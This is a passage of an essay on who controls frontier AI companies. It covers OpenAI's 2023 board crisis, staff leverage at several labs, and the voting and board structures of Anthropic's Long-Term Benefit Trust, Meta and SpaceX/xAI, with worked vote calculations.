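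Nadella testified that he was very worried about the staff leaving "en masse", which would have been bad for both companies, The American Bazaar reported. It is unclear what he asked of the directors. McCauley said that Nadella seemed interested in restoring the old leadership, while he denied having demanded Altman's reinstatement (People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*). Both could be true, because OpenAI depended so heavily on Microsoft that Nadella did not need to demand anything.

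When the board dismissed Altman, the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale at risk, which gave employees who held equity a financial reason to want him reinstated quickly. Nobody has established how many of the signatories were hoping to sell. The threat to the sale could not have restored Altman without the staff, because investors had no votes on the nonprofit's board and its directors had no duty to protect the share price.

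The directors never gave the staff or Microsoft much more explanation than the announcement, which made the other pressures stronger. Nadella said he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candor, according to WIRED. Murati supported Altman's return even though her own evidence had helped to remove him, and Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him proof of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. A board with a loyal staff could survive saying so little, but at OpenAI hundreds of people had to choose between a chief executive they knew and directors most of them had probably never met. Sutskever admitted that he had wrongly expected employees not to "feel strongly either way".

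### Who chose the new board

Text messages that Musk's lawyers put in evidence show how the new board was chosen. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reports that Altman proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Summers too "mercurial". Altman replied that he would accept Summers to save the company, and asked whether the Microsoft executives could "live with it". Summers joined the board, so Microsoft's doubts did not block every candidate.

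Microsoft did have some influence over the choice of new directors. Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 candidates, according to WIRED, and he objected to two because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. One person he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, formerly head of the Gates Foundation, became a director in March 2024. Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it, GeekWire reported. Microsoft also obtained a non-voting seat on the board, which it later gave up.

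Altman's part matters more for the question of control because he helped choose the people who would supervise him. Two of them, Taylor and Summers, then commissioned WilmerHale's inquiry into his dismissal, and a dismissed executive does not normally have a say in who reviews his dismissal. This does not make WilmerHale's findings wrong, and Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the two men's independence.

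### Whether the right was empty or badly used

People who believe that the board's right to dismiss was worth nothing in practice can argue as follows:

1. A right to dismiss a chief executive is worth having only if he stays dismissed.
2. OpenAI could not function without its staff and Microsoft, and both could walk away.
3. Both would have backed Altman in any serious conflict with the board.
4. The directors would always give in before they let the company collapse.

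So the board's power lasted only until Altman contested it. Stokel-Walker (2026) concludes more cautiously in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the mechanisms for overseeing AI companies may be weaker than they look. In an Economist article quoted by TIME, Toner and McCauley moved some way toward this view, arguing that self-regulation is unenforceable under the pressure of "immense profit incentives" and that governments must play an active role.

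The evidence supports the claim about dependence well. It gives weaker support to the claim that the staff would always have sided with Altman, because they backed him without seeing the case against him, and Campbell's testimony shows that some of his support came from fear of the alternative. Nor would every director always have given in, since Toner, at least, was willing to consider the company's destruction.

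The opposing argument treats the right as sound and blames the people who used it:

1. The dismissal was lawful and fell within the board's discretion.
2. The directors made avoidable mistakes: they relied on second-hand evidence, warned nobody, had no committed successor and barely explained themselves.
3. Without those mistakes, enough of the staff and Microsoft would have accepted a new chief executive.

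WilmerHale's findings support the claims that the board acted lawfully and in haste. Sutskever agreed that the board had rushed, which he blamed on its inexperience, and WIRED reported that he also criticized the legal advice the board had received. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify, told the jury that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission.

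It is much harder to show that a better-run dismissal would have succeeded, because some of the mistakes may have been unavoidable. Warning Microsoft or interviewing a dozen employees would probably have alerted Altman, and the directors needed every vote they had. If he had won Sutskever back before Friday, the board would have split three to three and he would have stayed. But because the directors kept their plan secret, they had no allies when they needed to defend the decision.

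The settlement fits neither argument perfectly. If the board's right to dismiss Altman had had no practical force, he should have recovered everything at once. Instead, in return for the directors' resignations, Altman stayed off the board and accepted an investigation, and D'Angelo kept his seat. But Altman rejoined the board less than four months later, in March 2024, when WilmerHale finished the investigation and the board expressed full confidence in him and Brockman. Desmond-Hellmann and two other new directors joined at the same time.

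The directors' mistakes probably explain why they lost so quickly and completely. But a more careful board would still have faced the equity holders, Microsoft and a popular chief executive, and could easily have lost too. On this evidence, the board's right to dismiss its chief executive allowed it to start a crisis and extract concessions, but not to install a successor whom the staff rejected.

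A new attempt to dismiss the chief executive would be harder in at least one respect, because the Foundation can now act only through the company's board. OpenAI's valuation has also risen about tenfold since 2023, so its equity holders have far more to lose. But OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in 2026, and that many people may find it harder to agree on a walkout over a weekend.

### Whether staff check executives elsewhere

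In November 2023 OpenAI's staff supported their chief executive against the board. Employees who oppose their executives have had much less success. Employees' leverage also depends on the company needing them, and it may need them less as AI systems do more of the research.

Dissenters at OpenAI have mostly left without changing who was in charge. According to Sutskever's memo, Dario Amodei, then vice president for research, wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. In the memo, Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions, though Sutskever admitted that he did not know them precisely. Brockman stayed, and in 2021 Amodei and six others left to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors.

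In May 2024 Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's safety leaders, resigned and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic. TIME reported that Altman conceded OpenAI had more to do, but that month the company disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping future models under control. At the end of the year it dissolved Campbell's team, which prepared for the risks of AGI. About half of its members left the company instead of taking other jobs there.

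At xAI, Musk started in 2023 with eleven co-founders. Six had left by mid-February 2026, and according to press reports in late March, the last had left too. Some went to other laboratories or started companies. Musk remained in command and said he was rebuilding the company. The co-founders never made a joint public demand, so xAI lost their expertise but Musk faced no attempt to overrule him. A joint demand would not have threatened his position as one threatened the directors at OpenAI, because he controlled the shareholder vote as well as running the company.

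Meta's case is similar. In the summer of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg gathered the company's AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, whom he had hired from the data company Scale AI. Several researchers left within weeks, and at least two of them returned to OpenAI. In November 2025 Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's AI research laboratory in 2013, announced that he would leave to start his own company. Zuckerberg kept both Wang and the new structure, so LeCun's exit looks more like a result of the change in strategy than a check on it.

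Google's employees have come closest to changing a decision against their executives' wishes. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told employees that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but employees gained no say over who ran the company.

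Later campaigns at Google achieved less. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In May about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, but it did not. In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles.

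## A trust beside a bloc of founders: Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders, voting through Founder LLC, cast just over half of the votes on almost everything else that goes to shareholders. Employees also receive a special class of voting shares, which gives them a formal say on a few questions. OpenAI's staff had no such say in November 2023.

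The trust dates from 2023. Reuters saw an early copy of the plan for the founders' share in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The share was created when Anthropic listed on the stock market on November 19.

### Five classes of shares

In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus of October 26, Anthropic calls the structure "novel" and describes five classes of common stock.

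| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits and assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; otherwise no general vote | None |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One vote per share, together 49.9% | Yes |
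| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The two shares that matter most for control have no investment value, but the co-founders also own a lot of Class A stock. Their holdings, as listed by Financial Express from the November version of the prospectus, add up to about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options and some shares that chief executive Dario Amodei votes on other people's behalf. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company. That implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, so the seven co-founders own about a tenth of Anthropic.

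They are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei (the company's president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and whom people often call a co-founder, is not a member of Founder LLC and has no part in its vote (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

Amazon and Google own Anthropic stock but cannot vote it on general matters. They also sell computing power to Anthropic, which gives them leverage that doesn't depend on votes.

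### Who elects the directors and who can dismiss the chief executive

The board has seven seats. The trust fills four of them, and Founder LLC's majority of the general vote decides the other three. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) worked out from the charter in force on October 7, before the listing, who had elected each director:

- The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Its fourth seat was vacant.
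- Holders of common stock had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei.
- Holders of voting preferred stock, meaning the company's private investors, had elected Yasmin Razavi.

Investors lost their separate board seat when the company listed, because the founders' share now decides the vote for all three directors the trust does not choose.

The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It can only elect and remove directors, so it would have to put four people on the board who were willing to dismiss him. On a full board, those four could outvote the other three. Even if all six of his co-founders turned against Amodei, they could replace only three directors and would still need the vote of one the trust had chosen.

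With the fourth trust-elected seat vacant, the board had six members, three from each side. Under the pre-listing charter, the chief executive breaks ties as long as he is a director and has no conflict of interest. Amodei, his sister and Razavi could therefore have beaten the trust's three directors on a contested budget or product decision. In a vote on his own job, Amodei would presumably have a conflict and lose the tie-break, but a tied motion to dismiss him would fail anyway. The trust can remove this disadvantage whenever it likes by filling the seat, and loops urged it to do so.

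The trust may also have less control over its fourth seat than over the other three. Anthropic's prospectus says the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, discussing the filing in his newsletter thezvi, calls one of the Class T seats "trickier" than the rest. If the trust needed anyone else's agreement to fill that seat, it would control only three of the seven directors by itself, less than a majority.

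Anthropic counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because the trust elects most of the directors. The trust is the controlling holder, even though the founders have more votes. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the resulting exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors, a seat that would otherwise go to an independent director. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell.

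### Why new shares never dilute the founders

Founders usually hold supervoting shares with a fixed number of votes each, so their combined weight shrinks whenever the company issues new stock. Class F instead has a fixed percentage of the vote, and the number of votes behind it changes. If all the Class A shares together carry $A$ votes and the Class F share carries $F$, then

$$\frac{F}{F+A}=0.501,\qquad\text{so}\qquad F=\frac{0.501}{0.499}\,A\approx 1.004\,A.$$

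Suppose Anthropic has 10 billion Class A shares. The single Class F share then carries about 10.04 billion votes, or 50.1% of the total. If Anthropic issues another 2 billion Class A shares, the Class F share rises to about 12.05 billion votes and still has 50.1%. Founders with a fixed 10.04 billion votes would have dropped to 45.6%. The Class F share also gains votes when Amazon or Google sells Class N stock to an unaffiliated buyer. Those shares turn into Class A shares and gain votes, and the Class F share gains slightly more.

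The founders' votes also don't depend on how much stock they keep. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and under most founder-controlled structures they would lose most of their votes by doing so. At Anthropic, a co-founder can give away 98% and keep an equal say in how Founder LLC votes, Lichtenberg reports. This makes the charitable pledges much easier to honor, but the people directing most of the general vote may one day have very little money at stake. Anthropic warns investors that the interests of Founder LLC and of the trust may differ from theirs, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

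For now, the founders' total share of the vote is higher than 50.1% because they also vote their own Class A shares. Based on the figures above, they hold at least about a tenth of Class A, which adds at least about five percentage points if they all vote the same way.

With 50.1%, Founder LLC wins any ordinary vote even if every other shareholder opposes it. It can elect and remove three directors, defeat a shareholder proposal, or block a merger. According to the prospectus, as quoted by Lichtenberg, the Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome". But the founders cannot rewrite the charter alone, because with a full board the trust's four directors could refuse to propose a change the founders wanted. The founders could also vote down a change the trust's directors proposed.

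### Seven founders, four votes

Each continuing co-founder has one vote within Founder LLC, whatever their holding, and a majority directs the Class F share. Four of the seven can therefore control 50.1% of Anthropic's general vote. Fewer people will be enough if founders leave:

| Co-founders remaining | Votes needed to direct the share | Possible tie |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | Only if someone abstains |
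| 6 | 4 | 3–3 |
| 5 | 3 | Only if someone abstains |
| 4 | 3 | 2–2 |
| 3 | 2 | Only if someone abstains |

If the co-founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if six founders remain and split 3–3 over a merger that 60% of the Class A votes favor, the Class F votes also split 60 to 40, and the merger passes with 60% of the total. Public shareholders can decide a question only when the founders are deadlocked, and even then the founders' own Class A shares count toward the result. Founders who want protection from investors therefore have a good reason to settle their disagreements before a vote.

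The equal votes restrain Dario Amodei in one respect, since he needs three of his six co-founders to agree with him. At SpaceX, by contrast, the recent listing concentrated power in Elon Musk, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. But one of Amodei's six co-founders is his sister, and two people who usually vote together have more influence than their two votes suggest. As an illustration, if every other founder tossed a coin, a founder voting alone would be on the winning side about 66% of the time, and a pair who always agreed about 81% of the time. No public evidence shows how the seven vote or whether they have ever had a serious split. They left OpenAI together and have stayed together for over five years, so the important question may be how often a majority of them would oppose Amodei.

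### When the founders' share ends

Class F has no fixed expiry date, but it ends once the number of the seven co-founders in Founder LLC has been below three for 90 days. Class A holders would then have all the general votes and choose the three directors the founders choose now.

At that point, according to KSL, the board would also become staggered, with directors serving three-year terms. Many American companies have given up staggered boards because they make directors less responsive to shareholders. While the trust keeps its Class T share, staggering would add little protection, because someone who bought every Class A share could still elect no more than three of the seven directors. Staggering would matter much more if the trust's share were also gone, because it would then delay a takeover of the whole board.

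Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic until well after the date by which the company expects transformative AI, and the trust to run it after that. The rules support the first prediction, since five of the seven founders would have to leave before the share ended. The second seems right only if the trust still has its rights by then.

### Whether the founders and employees can override the trust

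The trust's right to appoint directors is secure only if the rules make it hard to take away. Some of those rules are in Anthropic's charter, and others are in the trust agreement, the contract under which the trustees act. Anthropic had not published that agreement by October 7, according to loops.

The charter gives the trust good protection. Under Delaware's default rule, a class of shares gets a separate vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights. The pre-listing charter allowed Class T to be converted into ordinary stock, but loops found that this required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. No clause in that charter let other shareholders override the trust, so loops concluded that any such power must come from the trust agreement.

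Stockholders almost certainly have some power to override the trust. Zach Stein-Perlman argued in 2024, in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, that they could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it on terms that nobody outside could check. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a scholarly paper that treats the power of a supermajority of investors to terminate the trust as a settled feature of the design. The size of that supermajority is less certain. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists two routes for the period before November 2025, one requiring 75% of the voting power and the other requiring majorities of founder and preferred stock. That entry is machine-compiled, so it deserves little weight.

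The listing changed who could use such a power, which began as a safeguard for investors. If a 75% rule based on general votes still applied, investors could not reach the threshold without Founder LLC, because all the Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the votes. Founder LLC could reach it with about half of the Class A votes.

Mowshowitz goes further, reading the October prospectus as giving the founders and employees together the power to overrule the trust. The cover page neither confirms nor rules this out, because it says that employees' Class E shares vote "only on certain limited matters" without naming those matters. Press accounts of the filing describe the powers of the trust and the founders but don't mention a joint override. For now, the claim should count as one careful reader's interpretation.

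Class E does look like one half of a joint vote, though. It has no economic value, votes only on special questions and, by Mowshowitz's account, expires when the founders' Class F does. Mowshowitz also says that employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, but most of the votes would presumably go to a much smaller number of early staff with large holdings to pledge, who are also the employees most likely to know the founders well.

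If Mowshowitz is right, a fight over the chief executive might go as follows:

1. The trust's directors dismiss Dario Amodei by four votes to three.
2. The founders and a large enough share of the Class E votes act together to override the trust.
3. The founders' majority of the general vote then elects a new board, if the override has removed the trust's appointment right.
4. The new board reinstates him.

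That would be a lawful version of what happened at OpenAI, with votes instead of threats to resign. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, spent the weekend of OpenAI's crisis assuring investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. He had a point about the law, since OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, whereas Anthropic's must give shareholders' interests some weight. But the trust did not elect a majority of the board in 2023. Once it has four directors in place, a surprise dismissal is legally possible. The staff's loyalty and the company's need for computing power don't depend on the charter.

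Stokel-Walker found that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement among several parties, which would make an override slow and unlikely to happen quietly. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its Class T share, and says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the share. This fallback is much weaker than the trust because the balancing duty binds directors only loosely.

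### The trust's record since 2023

Anthropic planned for the trust to elect some of the directors at first and most of them later. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, gives September 2027 as the promised date for a majority. On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Narasimhan and that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board. This was about 17 months before the date Kingston gives, but more than two and a half years after Anthropic created the trust.

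The majority lasted 38 days. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned on May 22, presumably over a conflict of interest, and the trust had not replaced him by October 7. So for at least four and a half months before the listing, the trust was entitled to a majority of the board but had only half of the directors.

There is some doubt even about the April majority. Anthropic's announcements about Kreps and Hastings said that the trust had appointed them, but its February 2026 announcement about Liddell did not. loops concluded that the trust must have appointed him, because no other seat was left. Kingston at first inferred the same, then decided that Anthropic had more likely counted Daniela Amodei as the trust's fourth director. In that case the trust's majority would have depended on the company's own president, but loops's account fits the charter better.

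The trustees have changed a good deal too. The founders helped to choose the first ones. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, at least on the rules Anthropic has published, though the trust agreement could contain others. Four of the five seats had occupants at the time of the October prospectus:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity.
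- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist and former dean of science, joined on October 21, five days before Anthropic published its prospectus.

When Anthropic announced the appointment of the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Shah praised his background in law, governance and international affairs, but by August 2026 he was no longer a trustee. At the listing, half of the sitting trustees had served for less than five months, a short time to learn enough about an AI laboratory to challenge the people who run it.

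UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* notes that Stubbs has written about how models may give different answers to the same question, a weakness in research that relies on AI. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on defense and technology. He is probably the trustee best equipped to follow a technical argument about a model.

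No public record shows the trust removing a director, stopping a decision or openly disagreeing with Anthropic's management. Stein-Perlman complained in 2024 that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked, and nothing since has shown this. The trust has used its right to appoint directors several times without visible conflict. Hastings, Narasimhan and Liddell have led or advised large organizations, and none is an AI safety researcher. Management may have welcomed them all, and it may also have avoided proposals that the trustees would have opposed.

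### The critics and the company

Critics first question how the trustees were chosen. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' part in selecting the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. He called the design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders' influence should fade as trustees elect their own successors, and trustees hold no equity, so they don't gain when the share price rises. But a body that picks its own members can keep its founders' outlook for a long time. Two attorneys general watch OpenAI's Foundation, whereas the trust doesn't have to make any public filings about itself, as loops points out.

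Critics also question the trustees' expertise. Stein-Perlman worried that the two AI safety specialists among the trustees had left without comparable replacements. Kingston thinks the trust represents foreign policy and economic disruption well, but not the danger of losing control of AI systems, although Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good-governance body, not a safety body. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current four cover the last three areas fairly well, but Stubbs's appointment only partly fills the gap in AI safety.

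The gap matters more because the trust has a role in technical decisions. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Yet the trust's formal tools for this are indirect. It advises leadership on major decisions about AI risks, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Under the pre-listing charter, Anthropic also had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or of most of the shares. Frazier had seen no explicit mandate for the company to defer even to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. At OpenAI, a committee of the Foundation has that power on paper. The Anthropic trust's final sanction is to replace directors, which is poorly suited to stopping a release planned for the following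 week. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives more detail on who makes those decisions.

The mission doesn't constrain directors very tightly either. According to its prospectus, Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. A director could cite that purpose to delay a model, or to release it quickly so that a less careful rival doesn't take the lead. Anthropic told investors that its culture treats frontier capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing", which may make conflicts between the two look rarer than they are. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI, and that it won't slow the frontier on its own. Trustees who accept that reasoning could approve almost any pace of development in good conscience.

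Anthropic created the trust to address a weakness in public benefit corporations. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that this legal form does not make directors accountable to anyone other than stockholders. Directors who know that a trust with no financial stake can replace them have a reason to take the mission seriously. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the lawyers who drafted the trust explain that Anthropic wanted a structure that would commit it to safety and still allow investors to make a profit. This is a sound argument for preferring a trust to a bare statement of purpose, but it leaves open how firmly the trust should be able to resist the founders.

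Anthropic gives a different justification for Class F. It considers the seven co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The share also makes a hostile takeover much harder, and Anthropic has long warned about powerful AI falling into the wrong hands. Without Class F, an investor could buy enough stock to elect three directors, block charter amendments and pressure the rest of the board. With it, the founders and the trust can each stop the other from changing the charter, but outside investors can't stop either of them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put growing pressure on the structure. At least on control, the new share shifts much of that pressure from the market to the founders.

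The scholarly paper that Fortune describes rates Anthropic's design above OpenAI's, though it argues that neither company has solved the conflict between mission and money. The main difference it identifies is that a supermajority of investors can end Anthropic's trust. Critics regard that as the trust's greatest weakness. The case for the provision is that a mission body investors cannot formally end may not survive their pressure anyway. A scholar quoted in the same article would not be surprised if OpenAI, struggling to list at a good price, asked the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement. An agreed procedure with a high threshold, known to everyone in advance, is at least harder to bend than a private negotiation.

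That defence depends on a high threshold and on voters who are independent of the managers the trust supervises. Before the listing, outside investors were an important part of any supermajority. If the founders and their longest-serving employees can now reach the threshold together, the trust could lose its powers to the executives it oversees.

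## A founder with most of the votes: Meta and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive of Meta and has about 61% of its shareholder votes. Elon Musk holds the same positions at SpaceX, which owns xAI, and has more than 82% of its votes. Neither man owns most of his company's stock, but both have majority control through supervoting shares that carry ten votes each. Neither company has anything like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's Foundation, which have a separate right to choose directors.

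### How a tenth of the shares can outvote the rest

Suppose that a founder owns a fraction $f$ of a company, all of it in ten-vote shares, and that everyone else's shares carry one vote. The founder's share of the votes is

$$v=\frac{10f}{10f+(1-f)}=\frac{10f}{1+9f}.$$

The founder has a majority when $10f$ is larger than $1-f$, so $f$ must exceed $1/11$, or about 9.1%. In a company with 1,100 shares, a founder with 101 of them has 1,010 votes and everyone else has 999. With $k$ votes per founder share, the threshold is $1/(k+1)$, so twenty-vote shares would lower it to about 4.8%.

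A founder who owns more than the minimum can keep a majority of the votes while the company issues a lot of new stock. A founder with 20% of the equity has 71% of the votes, and the company could more than double its number of shares, selling all the new ones to outsiders, before the founder lost that majority.

The threshold is higher if other people also hold ten-vote shares. If they own a fraction $g$ of the company in that form, the founder needs $11f>1+9g$. A founder's control can therefore increase after a listing, as those holders sell. Facebook, as Meta was then called, gave supervoting shares to all its early holders when it listed in 2012, and Zuckerberg's share of the votes grew as the others sold, according to the Reuters reporters Wang and Binnie. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also kept supervoting shares when their company went public.

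### What Zuckerberg and Musk own

On April 1, 2026, Meta had about 2.2 billion Class A shares with one vote each and 342 million Class B shares with ten, according to the *Proxy Statement* (2026) it sent to shareholders before its annual meeting in May. Zuckerberg controlled 99.8% of the Class B shares, which gave him about 13.5% of all shares and 60.8% of the votes. If the shares he sold became one-vote shares, he could sell about 110 million, nearly a third of his holding, and still have a majority of the votes. The other 19 directors and executive officers together had less than 0.1% of the votes.

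Musk has a majority of SpaceX's votes by every count, though his exact share depends on which shares are included. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), filed nine days before the company's shares began trading on June 12, gives him 85.1% of the votes before the offering. He would have 82.4% afterwards, or 82.3% if the banks selling the shares used their option to buy more. A table in the same filing gives 84.4% because it includes 350 million Class B shares that he could buy with stock options.

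Musk's economic stake is less clear. A filing in August put it at 48.4%, as reported in trend's *Pflichtmitteilung*, but that includes the options and about 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares, which become fully his only if SpaceX meets certain targets. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, the targets include colonizing Mars and building data centers in space, and SpaceX calls them "improbable". Without the options and restricted shares, Musk owns about 36% of the company. He can already vote the restricted shares, but if he forfeited them all, he would still have about 79% of the votes.

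Issuing new stock barely reduces Musk's voting power. SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, closed in August and cut his voting power by less than one percentage point, according to The Motley Fool's *A New SEC Filing Reveals Exactly How Many Shares of SpaceX* (2026). Based on the share counts in the June filing, SpaceX could issue more than three times its total number of existing shares as new one-vote shares, and Musk would still have a majority of the votes.

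### From a Nevada start-up to a division of SpaceX

xAI has changed its legal form or its owner several times in three years:

1. In March 2023 Musk's new company registered in Nevada as an ordinary for-profit corporation. In April it became a benefit corporation whose purpose was to have a positive effect on society and the environment.
2. In May 2024 it gave up that status without announcing it.
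3. On March 28, 2025, xAI bought X Holdings, which owned the social network X, formerly Twitter.
4. On February 2, 2026, SpaceX bought xAI's parent company, X with it.
5. In June 2026 SpaceX, a Texas corporation, listed its shares. By October it was reporting the AI business as its "superintelligence" division, according to Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026).

The Future of Life Institute found that xAI was still describing itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation in May 2025, a year after it had stopped being one. The description appeared in xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its public purpose. Losing the status probably made little difference to how Musk ran xAI, since he could choose the directors and drop the public-benefit commitment whenever he liked.

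None of the mergers changed who was in charge. SpaceX accounts for the X and xAI deals as transactions between companies "under common control", because Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time. But SpaceX's merger with xAI left SpaceX's other shareholders bearing new financial obligations. Subsidiaries of xAI have agreed to pay about $20.2 billion over several years to lease computing equipment from Valor Equity Partners, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries now guarantees the payments. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, is a SpaceX director. Fortune (2026) reported before the listing that SpaceX had already committed more than three-quarters of the money it expected to raise, partly to repay debt that Valor, X and xAI's investors held.

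### The terms of the SpaceX prospectus

Musk's ten-vote shares would be enough to control SpaceX on their own. The company's charter gives him a second, separate hold on the board through the rights of Class B, of which he has about 93%:

- Class B holders, voting alone, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up. On a board of nine that is five.
- Only Class B holders can remove those directors, and they can do it at any time without giving a reason.
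- Class B holders can act by signing a written consent, without a meeting or prior notice. Musk could therefore replace a majority of the board with his own signature.
- All shareholders together elect the other directors, so Musk's 82% decides those seats too.
- Certain mergers, and any charter amendment that changes Class B's rights, need a separate vote of Class B.

The charter also protects Musk's job by letting only a majority of Class B remove him as a director, chairman or chief executive, so the directors cannot dismiss him even if all of them want to. Lucian Bebchuk, who studies corporate governance at Harvard Law School, told Wang and Binnie that this was uncommon. "Usually removal of the CEO is a decision left to the board," he said, and controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board. The difference matters most in a crisis, because SpaceX's directors would not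 have the time to act that the usual rule gives a board. Under that rule, a board can dismiss a controlling founder, who must then remove the directors to get his job back. In the meantime, the directors can publish their reasons, appoint someone else or go to court.

The 9.1% threshold does not apply to these rights, because they depend only on a majority of Class B. Other people hold roughly 400 to 500 million Class B shares, depending on which of the filing's two share counts is used. Musk's Class B shares turn into Class A when he sells them, so he could sell until he had only slightly more Class B than all the other holders combined. He would then own about 3 or 4% of SpaceX, but would still choose most of the board and be safe from dismissal. He would lose his majority in general votes much earlier, at around 12% of the equity. The 3 or 4% figure would fall if the other Class B holders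 sold, and SpaceX may issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities.

SpaceX's rules also make it hard for shareholders to sue on the company's behalf. These derivative suits, usually brought against a company's own directors or officers, are the normal way to challenge a deal that favors a controlling shareholder. SpaceX requires the plaintiffs to hold 3% of its shares between them, the highest minimum that Texas law allows and worth about $53 billion at the offering price. Apart from Musk, the only holder above 3% in the filing's ownership table is Gracias's group of Valor funds, though the table leaves out most outside investors with less than 5% of a class. Big funds could pool their shares to reach the minimum, but few would find that easy.

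The bylaws send nearly all disputes between shareholders and the company to the Texas Business Court, without a jury. If another court makes a final decision not to transfer a case there, the case goes to private arbitration. Shareholders may not bring class actions in court or in arbitration, so an investor with a small loss would have to pay for a case alone. SpaceX concedes that its reading of the law on federal securities claims is untested. In another company's case, a federal court has upheld a similar ownership threshold for derivative suits.

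A shareholder who gets past these obstacles must still show that a director or officer breached a duty and that the breach went beyond carelessness and involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers.

Shareholder proposals face similar limits. A proposer must have held 3% of the voting shares for six months and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. All shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18%, so any proposer has to solicit Musk himself.

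### What Meta's board can do

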